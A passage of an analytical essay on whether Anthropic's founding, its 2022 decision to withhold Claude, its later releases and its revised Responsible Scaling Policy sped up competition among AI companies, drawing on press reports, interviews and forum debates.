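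The critic is right that people who distrust the leading AI company will keep finding reasons to start another, and this is his strongest point. The same reasoning applies equally well to a fifth company or a sixth. But he never estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of Anthropic's founding. Most of his evidence concerns the founders' work at OpenAI, which would have happened even if they had never left. His evidence about Anthropic itself comes mainly from after ChatGPT's launch, when every competitor was speeding up.

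One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that he would have quit if he had agreed with them. He said he didn't have the time or energy to respond in detail, so his reply shows little more than that at least one well-informed insider disagrees.

Another reply accepted that Anthropic may have sped AI up but denied that this matters most. This reader argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work at the frontier, the work will still happen slightly later, done by people who worry less. He thought critics sacrifice far too much for small delays. Whether he is right depends on how small the delay would have been, and on whether careful people who join a frontier company change what it does. The critic thought they mostly don't, because executives decide which projects go ahead and need to keep investors happy.

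### Would the money and the rivals have come anyway?

Tallinn has defended his investment by saying that it made little difference, because the founders were prominent enough to raise the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation. Without him, he said, Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start, as other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. He thought the founders preferred investors like him because they didn't want pressure for profits to shape their early strategy. He conceded that having safety-minded backers may have helped them recruit.

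He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since he invested in a company that was worth about $900 billion by May 2026. He said that he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. He also conceded that if everyone in his position reasons that someone else would pay, then together they do make a difference. Another member of the same community had turned down a chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

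The record since then mostly supports Tallinn's argument. Former DeepMind researchers have founded more than a dozen companies since 2021 and raised at least $14 billion, the Financial Times reported. But investors put in much of this money after ChatGPT showed that chatbots could be popular. In May 2021, a dozen researchers with no product might have needed longer to raise $124 million from other investors, or had to accept less. Tallinn's argument also covers only the money. If any rich investor would have funded these founders, their decision to leave OpenAI mattered more than who funded them.

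Critics also blame Anthropic for the companies that came after it. In a forum discussion, one critic suggested that xAI and Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman's start-up, may have started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Someone else replied that both would probably have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The critic then made the weaker claim that they might not have raised such large sums so quickly.

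ChatGPT can't explain why Suleyman started Inflection, because he did so in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched. Anthropic may have influenced him, since it had just shown that a new laboratory could raise a lot of money without a product. But he would very likely have started a company anyway, because he had watched Google refuse to release its chatbot, he was well known, and Hassabis was willing to back both him and Anthropic.

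The answer is clearer for xAI, because Musk had already co-founded OpenAI and hardly needed Anthropic's example to start an AI company. By his own account, he fell out with Altman over Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. He was raising money for xAI in the months when ChatGPT had made investors most eager. Anthropic may have made his engineers more expensive to hire.

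## Did holding back Claude in 2022 slow the race?

Dario Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's motives by pointing out that, months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a working chatbot, Claude, and kept it from the public.

### What Anthropic had, and when

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). Perrigo gave a later date in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a 2024 profile for TIME. He wrote that the company had just finished training the chatbot in the summer, when Amodei had to decide whether to release it, and that ChatGPT followed about three months later. ChatGPT launched on 30 November, which would put Amodei's decision around the end of August.

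The two dates probably refer to different stages of development, because developers can keep improving a chatbot for months after first training it. Anthropic could have had a first version in the spring and a finished chatbot by late summer. So it could have launched its chatbot about three months before ChatGPT, or perhaps six months before if the spring version was already good enough.

It is harder to establish how good Claude was in 2022, because the judgments cited here come from the people who built it. Perrigo reported that the team was in awe of it. Anthropic implied that Claude had been well ahead of any public model when it explained the 2023 release by saying that the gap had become smaller.

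### Two reasons for waiting

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than offer it to the public. It explained this choice while discussing research that makes AI more capable, which it generally didn't publish because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

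Anthropic still wanted to build such models because it believed that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems and that some safety methods worked only on large ones. Training Claude without releasing it served two aims, to avoid hastening the release of dangerous technology and to keep Anthropic's safety researchers from being stuck with models far behind the frontier.

Amodei has since put more weight on his fear of a race. He told Perrigo he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026 he told Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, according to The Singju Post. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) and NDTV quoted the same words. Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning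 that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were but the public couldn't, so the first good release would close that gap all at once.

All these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success. Even the essay came out fourteen weeks after the launch, when waiting already looked like a sacrifice. The best evidence of what Amodei thought beforehand comes from someone who discussed Anthropic's plans with him in late October 2022. This person later remembered the policy as training models at the frontier for safety research, releasing only second-best ones, and letting other companies go first. The recollection was written long afterwards, in an argument about whether Anthropic had kept to the policy, so hindsight may have shaped it. If it is accurate, Amodei was worried about a race before ChatGPT launched.

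Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that concern about a race was the deciding reason for holding Claude back. If Anthropic had been waiting for safety tests, it would have released Claude when the tests came out well, but it released Claude after a rival had launched something similar. Amodei said the arms race had begun, so "now we can release our model".

The safety research was probably a real reason too. A company of about 50 people would have struggled to run a popular chatbot and study it at the same time, and even OpenAI had trouble keeping ChatGPT running.

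### When is restraint believable?

Any company can claim to care about safety, so outsiders need a way to tell which claims to believe. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, addresses this problem. Toner was a director at CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, and was also on OpenAI's board. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if it doesn't keep its word.

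The idea goes back to a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains. An employer can't see how able job applicants are, so it offers a higher wage to those with a certain level of education. If education is enough harder for less able people, only the more able ones find it worth getting, and the employer learns who they are.

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to an AI company. Delaying a product costs a careful company $30 million, because it can use the time for research, and a careless one $80 million. Only the careful company will delay. But if both expect the delay to cost $10 million, both will delay, and observers won't be able to tell which one is careful.

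*Decoding Intentions* covers four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money up front into something like a testing facility. It can accept costs that fall due later, which the paper calls installment costs. Or it can take on a reducible cost, which it pays up front but may earn back over time.

Toner and her co-authors compared the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them, with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue that it didn't expect to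 recover. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarised the paper as critical of the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" it may have triggered.

The delay was a weaker signal than it sounds, because in 2022 Anthropic hadn't announced that it was holding anything back. OpenAI's executives, the audience that mattered most that November, believed it wasn't holding back. The delay became a signal only in March 2023, when Anthropic described it publicly. By then it could influence regulators, investors and job applicants, but not the timing of ChatGPT's launch.

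It is also unclear how much Anthropic thought it would lose by waiting. OpenAI's staff expected little interest in ChatGPT. If Anthropic expected similarly little interest in Claude in August 2022, it would have seen little to lose by holding it back, and a less careful company might have done the same. Google had kept LaMDA from the public for years, partly for commercial reasons. Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but he interviewed Amodei nearly two years later.

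Anthropic also benefited from holding Claude back. Perrigo reported that the decision led many people in the AI safety community to see Amodei as more credible than Altman, and a good reputation among safety researchers helps a company hire them. The delay was therefore at least partly what the paper calls a reducible cost.

### Altman's objection and Toner's reply

Sam Altman was angry that Toner, a member of his own board, had published the comparison. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that the New York Times saw an email in which he described reprimanding her. Altman thought the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. A person familiar with the matter told BNN Bloomberg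 (2023) that Altman feared regulators would take her criticism as a sign of deeper problems.

Toner defended the paper as academic work. She emailed the other directors to tell them about it and offered to answer their questions. Dewey Murdick, CSET's head, gave a similar defence in an interview with Axios (2023). He said the paper was about how competing companies could show their intentions in ways that would hurt them if they backed away, since a company risks nothing by saying "trust me". He was defending his own centre's work, but his description matches the paper's argument.

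The dispute then shifted from the paper to Altman's response. Bloomberg's sources said he misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that the others agreed Toner should resign. Toner went further in May 2024, accusing him of lying to other board members to push her out, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner had reason to justify firing Altman, since she was one of the four directors who voted for it in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned days later. But Mira Murati's court testimony about him makes the accusation more plausible. The paper was at most the last of several causes of the firing. Toner said the four directors had stopped believing Altman after years of such incidents.

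Altman reportedly objected to a director criticising the company in public during an investigation. In his reported objections, he did not dispute the paper's claims about Claude.

### How much time did the delay buy?

If Anthropic had launched Claude at the end of August 2022, the public would have had a good general chatbot three months before ChatGPT. The table compares that scenario with what happened and with what OpenAI had planned before it heard the rumour about Anthropic.

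| What Anthropic does | First good public chatbot | Time gained compared with launching Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launches Claude when it is ready | End of August 2022 | None |
| Holds Claude back, but rumours reach OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | 3 months |
| Holds Claude back, and OpenAI isn't worried | About 14 March 2023 | 6½ months |

The middle row shows what happened. Amodei's estimate that "the world probably gained a few months" is consistent with it, though he didn't mention the months lost to the rumour. More than half of the possible delay was lost because OpenAI expected a launch that Anthropic apparently wasn't planning.

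Even an unpopular launch of Claude in August would probably have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT by the middle of September, provided its chatbot was far enough along by then. A mere rumour of a launch led OpenAI to release ChatGPT in thirteen days. Claude might have flopped, since Anthropic was little known and had few computers to spare, and the public had ignored or mocked earlier chatbots. But holding it back would still have delayed ChatGPT by about two and a half months.

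These are months of delay to a product. The delay to AGI would be anything from about a week to three months if we apply Christiano and Habryka's guesses about ChatGPT, which brought the first popular chatbot forward by a similar amount. The time was also most useful to people who knew they had it. Anthropic could study Claude, and OpenAI was testing GPT-4 from August onwards, but governments and the public didn't know they had extra time to prepare.

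The last row also shows roughly what would have happened if Anthropic had never built a chatbot, so holding Claude back only limited how much Anthropic sped up the race.

### Would secrecy have worked better?

One reader who replied to Anthropic's essay on a forum ranked a laboratory's options from least to most likely to speed up AI: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors find out about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it. The reader put Claude in the third category and thought Anthropic deserved credit for resisting a temptation that start-ups usually give in to. Another reader warned against giving a company too much credit just because it could have done something worse.

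Complete secrecy would have been difficult between former colleagues, and Anthropic needed to recruit staff and raise money, which is hard to do without telling anyone what you have built. A third reader pointed out that knowing something is possible can be most of what a competitor needs to copy it.

That kind of leak mattered little here, though, because OpenAI already had its own chatbot. The rumour was harmful because it led OpenAI's executives to believe, wrongly, that Anthropic was about to launch. What they knew about Claude alarmed them, and they didn't know enough about Anthropic's plans to be reassured. Anthropic could have prevented this by keeping Claude more secret or by being more open about its plans.

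### Would a public promise have worked better?

Anthropic could have announced that it wouldn't release a chatbot until somebody else did. Whether this would have helped depends on what OpenAI wanted.

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. If OpenAI faced the same incentives, a promise from Anthropic to hold back would have been useless, because OpenAI would have gained by launching early anyway.

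But OpenAI had planned to wait for GPT-4, and dropped that plan when it thought it was about to be beaten. This looks more like an assurance game, in which each side is happy to wait as long as the other does. Suppose waiting is worth 3 to OpenAI if Anthropic also waits and nothing if Anthropic launches first, while rushing is worth 2 in either case. OpenAI should then wait if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Anthropic will. A rumour can lower that estimate below two-thirds, and a believable promise can raise it again.

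OpenAI might not have believed the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a country tries to reassure an adversary that it won't exploit a decisive lead in AI. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but the loss of reputation is probably too small to make the promise convincing when the gains from breaking it are enormous. In 2022 almost nobody expected enormous gains from a chatbot, so a promise from Anthropic might have been more credible then than it would be now.

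Anthropic's later record gives rivals a reason for doubt. Tech Newsday reported that in February 2026 the company removed its safety policy's binding commitment to halt development under certain conditions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety". The change doesn't seem to have deterred investors, given how much Anthropic raised later that year.

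A promise would also have revealed that Anthropic had a chatbot worth holding back, which might have attracted the attention it wanted to avoid. A private assurance to OpenAI would have avoided the publicity, but Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman, and competitors who discuss when to launch their products risk breaking competition law. A short public statement that Anthropic had no plans to launch a chatbot in 2022 would probably have done more good than harm. Anthropic would have given up little by making it, and OpenAI might have kept to its own schedule.

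### The price of waiting

Amodei told Kamath that the delay was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". Perrigo thought the delay had likely cost the company billions of dollars. Neither gave a calculation, and the figure depends on how popular Claude would have been. Kamath had also just told Amodei that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, so Amodei had a reason to describe the sacrifice as large.

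He is probably right that Anthropic lost its best chance to lead in consumer chatbots. The loss didn't cripple the company, which had a higher valuation than OpenAI by May 2026, but it may have mattered more for Anthropic's strategy of trying to influence its rivals by competing successfully. By waiting, Anthropic let OpenAI set the public's expectations of what a chatbot should be and how quickly companies should release one.

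In return for what it gave up, Anthropic delayed the start of the public race by about three months and gained some trust. One case can't show how unilateral restraint usually turns out. Among other unusual features of this one, a rival had a finished product, and Anthropic was a small company whose plans its staff's former colleagues could guess at. The case does suggest that a company acting alone can delay a release only until another company is ready and willing to make one, and that rivals' guesses about its plans can shorten the delay.

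Anthropic has since held back another model, this time publicly. *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before other companies built models equally good at hacking. Anthropic assumed from the start that this delay would be temporary and gave particular people something to do with the time, but it had done neither when it held back the first Claude.

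Two months later the company indicated that it wouldn't pause development on its own because the "least cautious" developers would catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. OpenAI announced a pause that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a delay of fixed length. By that measure it is hard to say whether Anthropic waited long enough in 2022, because it waited for a competitor rather than for Claude to pass a test.

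## Has Anthropic made its rivals move faster since 2023?

Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. By November 2026 Anthropic was ahead. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported record scores on a range of outside benchmarks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5.2 first after OpenAI and Google released new models later that month.

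| Date | Release | Where it stood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Claude | Behind GPT-4 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | Behind GPT-4, but able to read much longer texts |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Narrowly ahead of GPT-4 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Ahead at finding security flaws, but closed to the public |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's strongest public model so far |
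| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | First in independent tests |

Anthropic's effect on its competitors probably grew over these years, since a leading company has little reason to hurry when a rival is well behind. Anthropic's main strength in 2025 was coding, and the clearest reactions from rivals involve coding tools.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the model outperformed its peers and promised frequent updates over the following months. This surprised many people in the AI safety community, who had understood that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its rivals'.

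Their evidence was mostly recollection. Someone who had discussed Anthropic's plans with Dario Amodei in October 2022 remembered a policy of releasing only second-best models. One early investor had reportedly understood the same from Amodei, and a critic later wrote that a second early investor had too. Others said they had heard it from Anthropic's staff. But one employee recalled looking into the company's strategy before joining and getting only the vaguer impression that it would think carefully about when to release things. Other employees later described staying behind as a general aim of the early years, not a commitment.

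The written and recorded evidence contains no such promise. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic said only that it did not "wish" to speed up AI progress. In a podcast interview, Amodei said the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he said Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration after ChatGPT, but had since done a lot to stay on the frontier. By contrast, in its leaked investor presentation from that year, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

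Investors would hardly have read the presentation as a plan to hold back, though it doesn't strictly contradict the recollections, since a company could train the best model and release only the second-best. Amodei probably did say in 2022 that he intended to do this, since several people who spoke to him remembered it in similar terms. Anthropic then let them keep believing it, which helped with recruitment, and never announced a change of plan.

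Anthropic's defenders disputed that Claude 3 had moved the frontier. They pointed out that it did little better than GPT-4 except on one test of graduate-level science, and that it did worse on some tests than the version of GPT-4 OpenAI had released in November 2023. Epoch AI's index, on which Claude 3 Opus barely beat GPT-4, supports them. The dispute is a reason to be careful about trusting Anthropic's informal assurances, but it is weak evidence that Claude 3 made rivals move faster.

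### How a release can speed up a rival

Critics said Claude 3 was bad for "race dynamics". One member of the AI safety community thought the phrase combined several mechanisms, and discussed them one at a time.

If Claude 3 led OpenAI to hurry its next model, OpenAI would probably cut time from safety or product testing, because the model would still have to beat Claude 3. The writer didn't expect the next model to be dangerous enough for shorter testing to matter much in itself, but worried that it could set a precedent for later models. But a botched launch might embarrass OpenAI into testing more carefully the next time.

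A rival might instead move people and computing power from safety to capabilities. The writer thought OpenAI was unlikely to reassign its existing safety researchers, because they have different skills and would probably make the change public. New staff and chips were easier to redirect. OpenAI could also take resources from other projects, such as its video generator Sora, and this would do less harm than taking them from safety.

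A company's ideas can spread even if it doesn't publish them. When OpenAI announced a model that could fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, an outsider quickly guessed that the company might have trained it by moving the missing text to the end of each training example. Claude 3 could have given OpenAI similar hints. The writer thought it contained little that OpenAI didn't already know and, at worst, brought advanced AI three months closer.

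Whether the remaining effects are good or bad depends on what one thinks of Anthropic. A successful model brings it customers and investment, and the attention makes other companies more likely to copy its safety practices. The writer trusted Anthropic and counted both as benefits. Someone who thinks its safety methods won't work would count both as harms, because the money pays for larger models and the methods give everyone false confidence.

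The writer concluded that Claude 3 probably wouldn't make OpenAI release anything sooner, and later events support this. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4o, came out ten weeks later, on the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI timed it with Google in mind. GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. The writer said that a model from Anthropic as good as whatever OpenAI would have by January 2025 would change this view, because OpenAI might then put a much larger share of its new resources into capabilities. Anthropic eventually got that far ahead in one field.

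### OpenAI and the "wake-up call"

In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read, edit and run software on a programmer's computer. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, seven weeks later, and Google released one in June. The order suggests imitation but isn't enough to show it. OpenAI may have started work on Codex CLI before Claude Code came out, since it had offered models for writing code since 2021 and seven weeks is a short time to conceive and build a product.

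The evidence from March 2026 is much better. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI couldn't afford to be distracted by "side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* repeats these remarks from The Wall Street Journal. Sam Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were choosing which projects to cut. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy*, the Journal named Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger. Peers wrote in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that The Information had also reported the speech.

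OpenAI acted on it within weeks. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had cancelled Sora and was winding down such "side bets" and making its coding product, Codex, the centre of its plans.

This evidence is nearly as good as the memo and recording behind Google's code red. Simo told the whole company that a named competitor had overtaken it in an important market, and the company then moved its resources. She had a reason to exaggerate the threat, since she wanted staff to accept cuts, but executives preparing to take a company public don't usually like to admit that it has fallen behind.

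Simo stopped short of calling this a second code red, saying that OpenAI was acting as if it had declared one but that declaring "codes for everything" didn't make much sense, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. OpenAI had formally declared a code red three months earlier, when Google was the main worry, and had already delayed advertising and other projects so it could improve ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reported. It was also pushing hard on coding before the speech. Weekly users of Codex had roughly quadrupled since January, to more than two million, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly pivoting to a focus on business and productivity only* dates the release of GPT-5.4, a model aimed at coding, to earlier that month. Anthropic's success therefore seems to have sped up a change of priorities that had already begun.

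None of these reports describes OpenAI lowering its safety standards to catch up, which is an important difference from Google's response to ChatGPT. OpenAI made its cuts in consumer products, including Sora, which the Claude 3 analysis had suggested two years earlier as a source of spare resources. These cuts may be less harmless than the writer expected, because a video generator does little to help researchers build better AI, while a good coding model helps them every day.

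### Google's strike team

Google reacted too. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, summarising The Information, says Google DeepMind formed a special team under pressure from Anthropic's recent releases. Its researchers reportedly thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. In Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (21 April 2026), people familiar with the matter described anxious leaders trying to combine several of the company's coding projects. Some months later, The Information reported that Google was making the team permanent and widening its task.

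This evidence is weaker than the 2022 memo and recording because it comes from anonymous sources. Still, two news organisations reported similar worries, and Google could easily have denied the specific claim that it had a new team with a co-founder's attention. Google was also chasing OpenAI, which sold popular coding tools too, so Anthropic was probably the largest cause but not the only one.

If the reports are right, Google responded to Anthropic with a more fundamental change than it made after ChatGPT. The code red moved people towards launching technology that Google already had, while the strike team's job was to change how Google trains its models. Google was also training models on its internal software so that they could write code for its own engineers. This could speed up research, although Google's safety report that autumn found no significant acceleration of its AI research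 overall.

The companies also compete on price. Anthropic cut the price of its top models by a fifth with Fable 5.2, which put them 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). A price war doesn't clearly speed up progress, because it brings in more users but leaves each company with less money per user to spend on the next model.

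### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety rules?

The "race to the top" is Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it makes the race worse. Anthropic's best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards those abilities would require. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

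Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven others have done so since. It says that many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But the idea didn't come from Anthropic alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop it and pitch it to AI companies. He later joined Anthropic and led the policy's 2026 revision. Governments were also pushing for such policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce similar frameworks. OpenAI published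 its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Most of the other companies published theirs after that summit.

The resemblance between the documents is good evidence that companies borrowed from Anthropic's text, but not that they would otherwise have published nothing. The promise to governments is enough to explain why some companies acted after Seoul. Anthropic's influence on OpenAI is more plausible, because OpenAI published within three months, when few companies had made any commitments. The writer who analysed Claude 3 thought OpenAI wouldn't have adopted such a framework without Anthropic, but conceded that METR might have persuaded it. Anthropic most likely led companies to publish these frameworks some months earlier, and in more detail, than they otherwise would have.

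A published framework also has to change what a company does. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Defending against such tricks required work from many departments with other priorities, and the published goal got them to cooperate. He was in a position to see this, but he had also helped to run the policy, and he wasn't sure the result had justified all the effort. No one inside a rival company has given a comparable account.

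Companies can also copy the weaker parts of each other's safety policies. In October 2024 Anthropic widened an escape clause in its policy so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework six months later. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have seen the same problem.

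### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer promised a pause. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute explained in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that under the old pledge, if the company thought its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

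Anthropic had cut commitments from the policy before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the next level of danger before building models that reached the current one. That May it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its third level of security, shortly before Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need that level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company at the time. Anthropic lists the changes in the policy's changelog.

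Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the larger change to a "collective action problem", because the danger to the world depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

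Karnofsky gives other reasons too. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required the company to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments, and he thought it could do that only by stopping development, perhaps for years. This also put pressure on the people assessing the models, who had a strong incentive to find that a model wasn't dangerous, because otherwise the company would have to stop. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure.

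The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing protections. It requires a public risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Stricter measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises to follow them on its own only under certain conditions. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards or wait until it can. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will seriously try to adopt it but won't necessarily delay anything.

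The last of these promises puts the idea of a race to the top in writing, and Williams and Freund welcome it for that reason. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead may have little effect, because the leading companies are so close together. For example, OpenAI nearly matched Mythos at hacking within a month. With gaps that short, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no rival was about to catch up.

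Critics see the revision as a signal to everyone else to lower their standards. Karnofsky replies that the pledge wasn't doing much good, and that a company that made one only for show would abandon it as soon as it became a burden. He thinks it's better to change a bad rule early and openly than at the last moment. He also denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma that trust could solve, because he believes some firms just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

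Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would break. But they note that a real pause would have been a convincing warning, and that admitting to high risk in a report while carrying on won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

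The revision is direct evidence of a race, and it comes from Anthropic itself. A company that takes fewer precautions because it expects its rivals to go ahead without them is doing what critics of the race complain about, even if it is right about its rivals. Here Anthropic was responding to pressure from the other companies. Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't expect a policy like this to make any frontier company stop for long on its own. OpenAI announced a pause six months later, which at least raises the question of whether Anthropic gave up on its pledge too soon.

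### The restricted release of Mythos

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still held back its best model, Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations so that they could repair their software first. Simon Willison, an independent programmer with no stake in the company's reputation, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that he thought the restriction was necessary.

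A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, also for approved users only. Anthropic may have affected the date of the announcement, but probably not the decision to vet users. OpenAI was facing the same danger, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that it had started its programme for vetting security researchers earlier in the year and planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams. One of its researchers, Fouad Matin, seemed to criticise Anthropic's short list when he said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026) presents the release as OpenAI following Anthropic, which would make it a good example of a race to the top, but OpenAI's earlier programme weakens that reading.

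The restriction didn't stop rivals from catching up. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that, by early May, tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI must have trained most of that ability into the model before it heard about Mythos, so the result is stronger evidence that the companies were close than that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic.

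On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company was now more confident in its safeguards. Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests about hacking and biology and usually passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and OpenAI had nearly closed the gap. Any of these could have influenced the date. But Anthropic built the safeguards before the general release and kept restricting the unblocked version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that the two are the same underlying model and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. This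 system is much closer to OpenAI's approach in April than to a list of 40 partners, so the two companies may have learned from each other.

Anthropic's caution gave defenders some weeks to repair their systems, but it may also have hurt the company politically. When OpenAI updated its own hacking model in June to a level that rivalled Mythos, the Trump administration objected far less than it had to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The reason is unclear. If the administration objected more to Anthropic's models because Anthropic had said publicly how dangerous its model was, other companies have a reason to say less about theirs.

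## Would the race have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic?

The decisions considered so far came after OpenAI had built GPT-3. Imagining the race without OpenAI or Anthropic means changing something earlier, and the earlier the change, the less anyone can know about what would have followed. But there is good evidence about why OpenAI was founded, how soon other companies matched GPT-3, and why they hadn't built it first.

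### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. So OpenAI began with the argument that Google would build AI even if OpenAI's founders stayed out.

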